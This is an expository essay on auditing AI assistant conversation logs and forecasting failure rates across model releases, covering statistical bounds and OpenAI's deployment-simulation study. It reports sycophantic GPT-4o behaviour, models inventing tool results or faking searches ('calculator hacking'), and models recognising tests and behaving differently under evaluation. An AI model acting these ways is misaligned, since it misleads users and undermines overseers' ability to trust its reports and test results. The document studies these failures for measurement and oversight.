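Even a complete review of last month's log can miss a failure that starts next month. Suppose an assistant's system prompt contains the current date, and the model doubles every recommended dose if that date is 1 November or later. Graders read all 10 million October conversations, make no mistakes and find no failures. October's failure rate is then exactly zero, with no sampling uncertainty, but the model will start doubling doses on 1 November.

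This could happen without anyone intending it. For example, the assistant might look up doses in a database whose licence expires at the end of October, and guess them from then on.

An assistant with this fault and one without it could produce identical logs for October. Any calculation that uses only the log gives the same answer for both, so it can't correctly predict November for both. An engineer could find the fault by moving the date in the system prompt forward and asking the same questions. This experiment on the system works only if somebody thinks to test dates.

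### What has to stay the same

The argument from October's failure rate to November's has four premises:

1. The same system will be running in November.
2. It will receive the same mix of inputs.
3. Each kind of input will be as likely to lead to a failure as it was in October.
4. Nobody will behave differently because of the audit.

If all four hold, November's failure rate should be close to October's, apart from chance variation. A constant mix of inputs and a constant chance of failure for each input would be enough, because the overall rate is the average of those chances. The list also includes the system and people's reactions because they are common causes of change that the company can watch for.

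A system can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. The company rolled out one of them on 24 and 25 April 2025 without a prominent announcement, because it expected the effect to be subtle. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. Even an accurate audit of flattery in the first half of April could have failed to predict how much the model would flatter users in the last week.

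The mix of inputs can change with the seasons. Suppose 10% of October's conversations are medical, and the assistant fails in 1% of those and in no others, so the overall failure rate is 0.1%. If winter illnesses raise the medical share to 15% in November, the overall rate rises to 0.15%, even though the assistant is no worse at answering any question. Williams and colleagues also list world events, new applications and new third-party tools as reasons traffic might change.

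The third premise can fail even if the assistant gives the same answer to the same question. If a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a common painkiller on 3 November, an answer that was correct in October recommends too much in November. The audit's rule stays the same because it refers to the medicine's label, which now gives a lower maximum.

Finally, publishing the audit can change how people use the assistant. Suppose the report quotes a prompt that made the assistant recommend an overdose, and people share the prompt online. If 20,000 of November's 10 million conversations use the prompt and it still works, those conversations alone produce a failure rate of 0.2%.

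Testing for longer doesn't remove the need for these premises. An airline once wrote to Deming that nine of its new aircraft would have completed 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" by the time they entered service. He asked how past tests could cover every condition the aircraft would meet in future. After that letter, he required experts to specify the range of conditions before a test began, and told them the results would be valid only within that range.

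### The most that a change can add

A simple inequality limits how much the failure rate can rise if the traffic changes by a known amount. Let P be the distribution that results from picking one October conversation at random and noting its input and whether it failed. Let Q be the same for November. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

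TV(P, Q) = max over all events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

An event can be any property of a conversation and its outcome, such as "the user wrote in Welsh" or "the user asked about a child and the reply was a failure". "The reply was a failure" is also an event, so the difference between its two probabilities can't exceed the maximum. Therefore

November's failure rate ≤ October's failure rate + TV(P, Q).

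If October's rate is at most 0.1% and the distance is 5%, November's rate is at most 5.1%. If the 0.1% comes from a sample with 95% confidence and the 5% is certain, the 5.1% also has 95% confidence. The rate can reach this limit. If 5% of November's conversations are of a kind that never occurred in October, all of them fail, and they replace conversations that would have passed, the rate rises by five percentage points.

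The distance has two parts, one for inputs and one for outcomes. Suppose the verdict changes for 2% of October's conversations, and the mix of inputs then shifts by a distance of 3%. The first change adds at most two percentage points to the failure rate and the second adds at most three, for a total of at most five. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues prove a similar result in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2009) for classifiers trained on one kind of data and used on another. Their bound is looser because it counts the shift in inputs twice, which would allow an increase of eight points here.

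The same inequality appears in research on *conformal prediction*, a method that puts a range around a model's prediction so that it contains the true value in, say, 90% of cases. The standard guarantee requires old and new data to be interchangeable. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, tested the method on Australian electricity data and found a long stretch in which the ranges contained the true value much less than 90% of the time. They prove a limit on this loss in terms of total variation distances, and show that giving recent data more weight can reduce it. They acknowledge that relying on the result implicitly assumes these distances are small. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) gives a comparable bound for independent data. If the past distributions differ from the next one by 5% on average, a 90%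 guarantee falls to 80%.

### Why October's log can't supply the distance

No sample of past traffic can measure how much the next month will differ. An assistant with the date fault and one without it could produce identical October logs, yet November could differ greatly from October for the first and hardly at all for the second.

Measuring the distance is difficult even after November's data arrive. Almost no long conversation occurs word for word in both months, so the distance between two lists of complete texts is close to 100%. The auditor can instead use a coarser description, such as each conversation's topic and whether it failed. Coarsening cannot increase the distance, and the inequality still holds as long as the description includes the outcome. But if the auditor keeps only the outcome, the distance is the change in the failure rate. The inequality then limits November's rate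 to October's rate plus that change, which is true but useless as a forecast.

Even if we treat each month's texts as draws from an underlying distribution, estimating the total variation distance between the two distributions is impractical without formulas for them, according to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025). Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. If the classifier is wrong on 45% of new examples, drawn equally from the two months, the distance between the input distributions is at least 1 − 2 × 0.45, or 10%. A better classifier might reveal a larger distance, but this test doesn't show whether the same inputs now lead to different outcomes.

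Usage statistics also give a minimum distance, but only in hindsight. The share of ChatGPT messages that sought information rose from 14% to 24% between July 2024 and July 2025 (Harvard Gazette, 2025), so the distance between those two months was at least 10%. If the share rose steadily, the average distance between neighbouring months was at least 0.8%, eight times the limit that October's audit certified. These figures come from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) that has the same title as the later study of four countries. The working paper also found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total, a change of at least 17 points.

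Even with such large distances, failure rates may have changed much less. Suppose 0.2% of information-seeking messages lead to failures, compared with 0.05% of all others. Raising the information-seeking share from 14% to 24% increases the overall failure rate only from 0.071% to 0.086%. This calculation is much more useful than adding ten percentage points, but it assumes that the failure rate within each category stays the same.

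An auditor can prepare for such changes by certifying groups separately, for example by language, age range and length of conversation. If the failure rate is below 0.2% in each of ten groups, it is below 0.2% in any mixture of them, so the bound still holds if people in one group start to use the assistant more. It can fail if a new group appears or the assistant gets worse within an existing one. By the rule of three, adjusted for ten claims, showing this bound takes about 2,650 clean draws from each group, or 26,500 in total. Deming recommended something similar for analytic studies. He thought it nearly useless to compare two treatments for wheat on a random sample of all the world's farmland, because the average wouldn't show where one treatment was better. He preferred to test them under a few widely different conditions.

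Reweighting October's labelled data to match November's unlabelled inputs also has limits. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) describes pairs of problems that look identical in the available inputs, yet reweighting the old data greatly improves the result in one and makes it much worse in the other.

### A new sample every day

An auditor who can't forecast November's traffic can still measure it as it arrives. Deming (1942), in *On a classification of the problems of statistical inference*, recommended frequent small surveys of population and agriculture for economic planning. The United States had started a quarterly survey of unemployment in 1937 and soon made it monthly, according to Deming's encyclopedia article *Sample Surveys*. Each survey measured unemployment around the time of the interviews, so predicting the next month's figure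 still required a theory of the economy.

A *rolling audit* applies this idea to a log. Each evening, the auditor draws a random sample of that day's conversations and calculates an exact interval. The interval is valid for that day whatever changed overnight, because the sample comes only from that day's conversations. This takes many more labels for the same precision. Spreading 3,000 labels over 31 days gives about 97 a day, and even a clean sample of 97 gives an upper bound of 3.0%. For a daily bound of 0.1%, the auditor needs the full 3,000 labels every day. For all 31 daily bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about twice as many each day.

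Small daily samples can still detect large changes. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 2%. A sample of 97 has an 86% chance of containing at least one failure, but an alarm that sounds at a single failure would also sound on 9% of ordinary days. Raising the threshold to two failures reduces false alarms to fewer than 1% of ordinary days, but it also lowers the chance of detecting the change on the first day to 58%.

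Daily sampling detects failures only after they have begun. At a 2% failure rate and 323,000 conversations a day, about 6,500 conversations fail on the first day, before the auditor draws that evening's sample. If the company commits in October to sampling every day in November, it is guaranteed to have measurements later, but it can't know in October what they will be.

### Assigning users to models at random

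Random sampling is used to choose which conversations the grader reads. To compare two models fairly, a company can use *random assignment*, which means choosing at random which model each user gets. Without it, the company might compare the old model's failures in October with the new model's in November, and blame the new model for an increase that winter illnesses caused.

Suppose the company randomly selects 10,000 active users for the first two weeks of November and assigns half of them, again at random, to the new model. Each user has two possible outcomes, which are whether they would receive a dangerous dose recommendation in that period from the old model and whether they would receive one from the new model. The auditor sees only one of the two. But the outcomes of the 5,000 users assigned to the new model are a random sample of the outcomes all 10,000 would have had with it, and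 the same is true of the other 5,000 and the old model. Survey theory therefore applies to both groups. Fienberg and Tanur (1995) trace this connection between surveys and experiments in Neyman's work, where randomization was central to both.

If 50 users of the old model and 25 users of the new one receive a dangerous recommendation, the rates are 1.0% and 0.5%. The difference is 0.5 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.84. The interval holds even if users differ from one another and November differs from October, but it assumes that one user's assignment doesn't affect another's results. That assumption could fail if colleagues copied each other's answers.

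The comparison covers the two weeks of the trial. Deming warned that trials can't show the effects of taking a drug for longer than the trial lasted, and that machines that do well for three weeks may cause trouble after a few months. The new model might likewise do worse than the old one as users come to trust it and ask harder questions.

If the 10,000 users had volunteered, random assignment would still allow a valid comparison among them. Deming valued such results, since much of science comes from experiments on whatever patients or fields were available. An important difference found under any conditions is worth knowing about, but the difference might be larger, smaller or absent among other users.

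Even a well-run trial can miss a problem if it doesn't measure the right things. Before releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare the results. The tests measured ratings, preferences and usage, and the users seemed to like the model. OpenAI later concluded that the tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

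### When checking afterwards is enough

A company may not need a forecast if it can correct failures before they do much harm. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes such a setting in *Low-stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of a system's decisions, and only its average behaviour over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

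Christiano argues that changes in the inputs are then much less of a problem. The system may behave badly for a while after a change, but its developers keep retraining it on the new data, and the total cost of those bad periods is small. More formally, let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, k the delay before the system has learned from the latest data, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total shortfall, compared with a system that always does what its developers want, to grow no faster than

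ρk√T.

With 100 times as many decisions, this limit grows only tenfold, so the limit on the average shortfall per decision falls to a tenth. Standard proofs of such limits cover *convex* problems, where training can't get stuck in a local optimum that isn't the best solution. They don't cover neural networks, for which Christiano relies on a less formal argument.

A rolling audit can use the same reasoning, with a rollback in place of retraining. If an update raises the failure rate to 2% and the company takes three days to detect and reverse it, about 19,400 conversations fail. The harm is $388,000 if each failure costs $20, as the earlier vitamin C mistakes did, and almost $39 million if each costs $2,000, the average for the blood thinner. Detecting and reversing the update in one day instead of three would avoid two-thirds of the harm without any forecast.

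OpenAI responded this way in April 2025. It finished rolling out the update on a Friday and recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effects, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. This was probably soon enough for most users. But OpenAI linked such behaviour to mental health risks, and a rollback can't help someone who has already acted on dangerous encouragement.

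One objection to the low-stakes argument is that some failures are irreversible. An agent might delete a hospital's only copy of its records, or a model might help someone build a weapon. An audit the next day would record these failures accurately, but too late to prevent the harm. The problem is worse if many copies of a model fail at once, as they would with the date fault, or if the failure disables the log or the means of correction. Christiano's definition of low stakes excludes such cases, since it requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. He treats low-stakes alignment as one part of a larger problem and handling catastrophes as the other.

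People do need forecasts before they allow a system to take irreversible actions, and they can't always safely try the system out first. Williams and colleagues point out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms they want to predict. But needing a forecast doesn't make October's log a better basis for one. The evidence for a forecast has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments with altered dates or knowledge of how the system works.

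Companies can also make more decisions reversible. If an agent's large payments wait 48 hours before leaving the bank, and daily checks reliably find the bad ones, then checking after the agent has acted is enough for payments. This works only if the grader recognises a bad payment. Christiano warns that even when every decision is low-stakes, a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

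### How to word a certificate and a forecast

"With 95% confidence, the assistant fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations" is a poor summary of the October audit because the present tense suggests that the result also applies to November.

In 1941 Deming described how the US National Bureau of Standards separated predictions from records of past behavior when it tested electrical equipment. The Bureau issued a certificate if it was willing to predict how the equipment would behave after it went back to its owner. If the equipment was too poor for that, the Bureau might issue a report, which recorded only how the equipment had behaved during the test. The Bureau certified one resistor's value as correct to within 0.005%, a margin about 50 times as wide as the variation in its own measurements. It based the extra margin on years of experience with similar resistors. The certificate for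 October's log describes only October's traffic, so the Bureau would have called it a report.

PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a US auditing standard, requires financial auditors to include a warning when they report on a company's internal controls over its accounts. They must explain that projecting their findings to future periods is risky because the controls may become inadequate.

A certificate for the log could read:

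"The named pharmacists reviewed a simple random sample of 3,000 of the 10,000,000 conversations logged from 1 to 31 October and found none that broke the dose rule. We therefore have 95% confidence that, by their judgment, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the logged conversations broke the rule."

It uses the past tense and states the population, the grader and the method of selection, so readers know exactly what the 95% refers to. A forecast needs a different sentence:

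"We expect fewer than 1 in 500 conversations in November to break the dose rule. This assumes that the model, system prompt and tools stay the same, medical questions remain below 15% of traffic, and no medicine's label changes. We chose the 1 in 500 limit by judgement, because the monthly rate has never more than doubled in the past two years."

The forecast gives no confidence level because the random draw doesn't provide one. It allows twice the October limit, gives the reason, and lists conditions the company can check during the month. If a regulator changes a label on 12 November, the forecast lapses, but the October certificate remains valid.

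## How well past conversations predicted new releases

A forecast is easier to trust if earlier forecasts made with the same method have been checked. OpenAI has checked such forecasts for several of ChatGPT's models. Williams and colleagues had new models answer old conversations, used the replies to forecast how often each model would misbehave, and compared the forecasts with the rates after release. Their study is the main quantitative test of how well past logs predict model behavior in future traffic.

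### New replies to old conversations

The method, *deployment simulation*, starts with a uniform random sample of user messages from recent traffic. For each message, the software deletes everything after it in the conversation and has the new model write the next reply. A grader model then uses fixed instructions to check the reply for each kind of failure. The share of replies that fail is the forecast. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to a random sample of the new model's real replies.

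If this grader misses half of all failures both before and after release, the predicted and observed failure rates will be half what they should be, and the forecast will still look accurate. The study therefore tests how well the method predicts the grader's verdicts, but it doesn't test whether those verdicts are right.

About 700,000 of the study's 1.3 million conversations came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine cover misleading behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results.

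Each simulated conversation gets only one new reply. The old model wrote all the earlier replies, and the user never reacts to the new one. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

One reason to use real conversations is that models can often recognise a written test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, classified at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic. Models may also behave differently in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks, and all six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference.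 Telling it the test's purpose changed its results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. A conventional test can therefore overstate a failure rate as well as understate it.

### Predicting whether a failure becomes more common

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of failure will become more or less common with the new model. Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, the set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered nine categories of disallowed content over three releases, for 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

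Part of that gap comes from one category, extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change for all three releases, and the researchers counted each of those predictions as wrong. Without extremism, deployment simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7 of 10.

A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Among the 14 smaller changes, deployment simulation got 8 right and the prompts got 9. Over all 27 comparisons, deployment simulation got 20 right (74%) and the prompts got 16 (59%), a much smaller gap than 92% against 54%.

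Even when the forecast got the direction of a change right, it could be far off on the size. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the rate of hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 replies, while the simulated rate rose only from 12.2 to 20.2.

### Predicting the rate itself

The method also predicts failure rates. OpenAI compared forecast and real rates for 20 categories in each of three releases, 60 pairs in all, and reports a median error factor of 1.5. An error of that size would mean forecasting 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000 when the real rate was 10. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

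Reusing the old model's failure rates takes much less work than deployment simulation and predicts the new model's rates nearly as well. Some failures are always far more common than others, so anyone who knows the old rates can predict most of the pattern for the new model. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for deployment simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error factor is about 1.5 for both.

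The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
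| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Deployment simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase that nobody could have predicted from the old rates. But its forecast for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, was 21 times too low. The forecast suggested that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

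Williams and colleagues had publicly registered a test of whether deployment simulation would beat the old rates overall. If a forecast gives a failure the probability p, and K of N sampled replies later show that failure, its score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

A lower score is better because it means the forecast made the observed count more probable. The researchers subtracted the old rate's score from the simulation's score in each of the 20 categories. If neither method is better, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The researchers calculated the average difference for every combination of signs, about a million in all, and 66% of these averages were at least as favourable to the simulation as the real one (p = 0.66).

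The study found no overall improvement over assuming that nothing would change. With only 20 categories, it could have missed a modest improvement, but the simulation's average score was slightly worse. The simulation did worse than the no-change assumption on fabricated facts and better on lying about tools. These two differences nearly cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference.

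The simulation did better in categories whose rates changed more. Its estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. It is therefore most useful as a warning of change, though again a developer can't tell in advance which categories will change.

### How blind the test was

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The main findings use the April forecasts. Registering them before looking at the results prevented the team from fitting them to the outcomes, but a company deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only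 the March forecasts. Those didn't beat the old rates either (p = 0.64).

The team also found mistakes after seeing the results. It had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look less predictive than they were. Correcting this changed the main result from p = 0.20 to p = 0.66, and the team published both figures.

Deployment simulation predicted the real rate more closely than estimates from the difficult prompts did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the prompt-based estimates after seeing the outcomes. The prompt-based estimates were also a fairly weak baseline, because the researchers converted test scores into predicted rates using a line fitted to just three earlier models in each category. GPT-5.4 passed all the prompts about non-violent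 crime, so the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

### Changed conversations and an unfaithful test environment

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real conditions in which the model works. To separate these two errors, Williams and colleagues added a third measurement: after the release, they had GPT-5.4 answer a sample of its own conversations in the test environment.

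- GPT-5.4's simulated replies to GPT-5.2's conversations gave the forecast.
- GPT-5.4's simulated replies to its own conversations gave a rate with the right conversations but the same test environment.
- GPT-5.4's real replies gave the true rate, as measured by the grader.

Apart from sampling error, the forecast differs from the middle rate because the mix of conversations changed. The middle rate differs from the real rate because of the test environment. Expressed as ratios, these two errors multiply to give the total error. Suppose the forecast is 20 per 100,000, the middle rate is 10 and the real rate is 30. Using old conversations doubled the forecast, and the test environment cut it to a third. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.5.

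For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly faithful environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Since the errors multiply, the environment must have made the calculator-hacking forecast at least eight times too low.

The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software generated replies through a different pipeline from the one that serves users. They have since fixed this. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search or a file may return something different when the simulation repeats the request. OpenAI regards the result as good news, since engineers can improve a test environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask. That is reasonable, but the improved pipeline still needs to be tested on a new release.

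A developer can run part of this check before a release by having the current model answer its own recent conversations again in the test environment and comparing the failure rate with the one in the log. A large gap suggests that the next forecast for the same category may be inaccurate.

### Rates that move without a new model

A forecast also needs recent conversations, because the typical failure rate varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. The categories that changed most were an exception, with their largest changes coming when a new model was released.

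Besides changes to the system prompt, chance probably explains some of the weekly variation. The GPT-5.2 sample averages roughly 27,000 conversations a week. A failure that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies would appear only once or twice in a week's sample, so its measured rate could easily double or fall to zero by chance.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 used GPT-5.2 conversations from 11 December to 31 January, while the real rates came from 12 to 26 March. Williams and colleagues chose a long window to cover more kinds of use. They now think the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

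### Trying the same method on public chats

WildChat, a collection of volunteered conversations from 2023 and 2024, is open to outside auditors, who usually can't sample ChatGPT's log. Williams and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

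The WildChat conversations were two or three years old, but they predicted new releases surprisingly well. They even revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although the behavior was new with that model. In a companion analysis that added two older models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but not to support a limit on the failure rate such as 1 in 1,000.

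Forecasts based on WildChat were much less accurate for failures involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in its short chats. Sheahan and Carroll identified six such categories, and the errors for them were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. In the main study, hiding it from the grader raised the average error factor for misleading behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Forecasts of how often a model hides its uncertainty worsened most.

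Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, the two rankings were nearly identical. But this agreement doesn't show that either test predicts real failure rates, and the researchers had only OpenAI's traffic to check the results against.

### Simulating an agent's tools

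Replaying a coding agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent may edit files, run programs and contact other services, and its next step depends on the results. To keep an unreleased model away from live systems, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate these results. They tested this method on their sample of 120,000 employee runs.

The simulating model had four aids: the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool requests and responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model saw the real ending of a run and a simulated one, in random order, and had to pick the real one. The judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

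The judge was based on GPT-5.4, which also simulated the tools, so a better judge might notice differences that this one missed. Comparing failure rates is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own runs with simulated tools, its failure rates were about the same as in the real runs, allowing for sampling error. This suggests that the simulation is realistic, but it doesn't test a forecast for a new model. The researchers did make such a forecast, predicting that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

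### Where the random draw stops helping

If GPT-5.4 answers a random sample of GPT-5.2's eligible conversations, an auditor can calculate an interval for how often it would fail on all of them in the same test environment. A random sample taken after release gives a similar interval for GPT-5.4's real traffic. Neither calculation requires assumptions about users. At a rate of 35.2 failures per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 246 failures, and the estimated rate would have a standard error of about 2 per 100,000, so chance variation in that sample can't explain a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000.

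How closely the predicted rate matches the rate after release depends on how faithful the test environment is and how similar later conversations are to the sampled ones, and random sampling can't ensure either. The evidence for both is that past forecasts have been fairly close, but that pattern could end with the next release.

The 60 pairs of rates are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. They come from only three releases, and the 20 categories in each release share the same model, test environment and traffic, so their predictions tend to be right or wrong together. All three releases were chat models that one company released within about four months. The method would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is a single example of a fairly common failure. Williams and colleagues warn against relying on their results when a new model can do something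 its predecessors couldn't, because old conversations may never call on the new ability. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model built for very long tasks had failed during internal use in new ways that the company's existing pre-release tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access to the model while it built new tests and safeguards.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, still lists deployment simulation among the company's methods, alongside monitoring models during training and internal use. It lists fixed tests and adversarial audits as separate approaches.

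A safety limit based on such a forecast needs a wide margin. Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, all of them too low, so doubling every forecast would have set a high enough limit in 15 categories. Multiplying by four would have been enough in 19, all except calculator hacking. These counts come from one release, so they don't establish 95% confidence that a fourfold margin would be enough for the next one.
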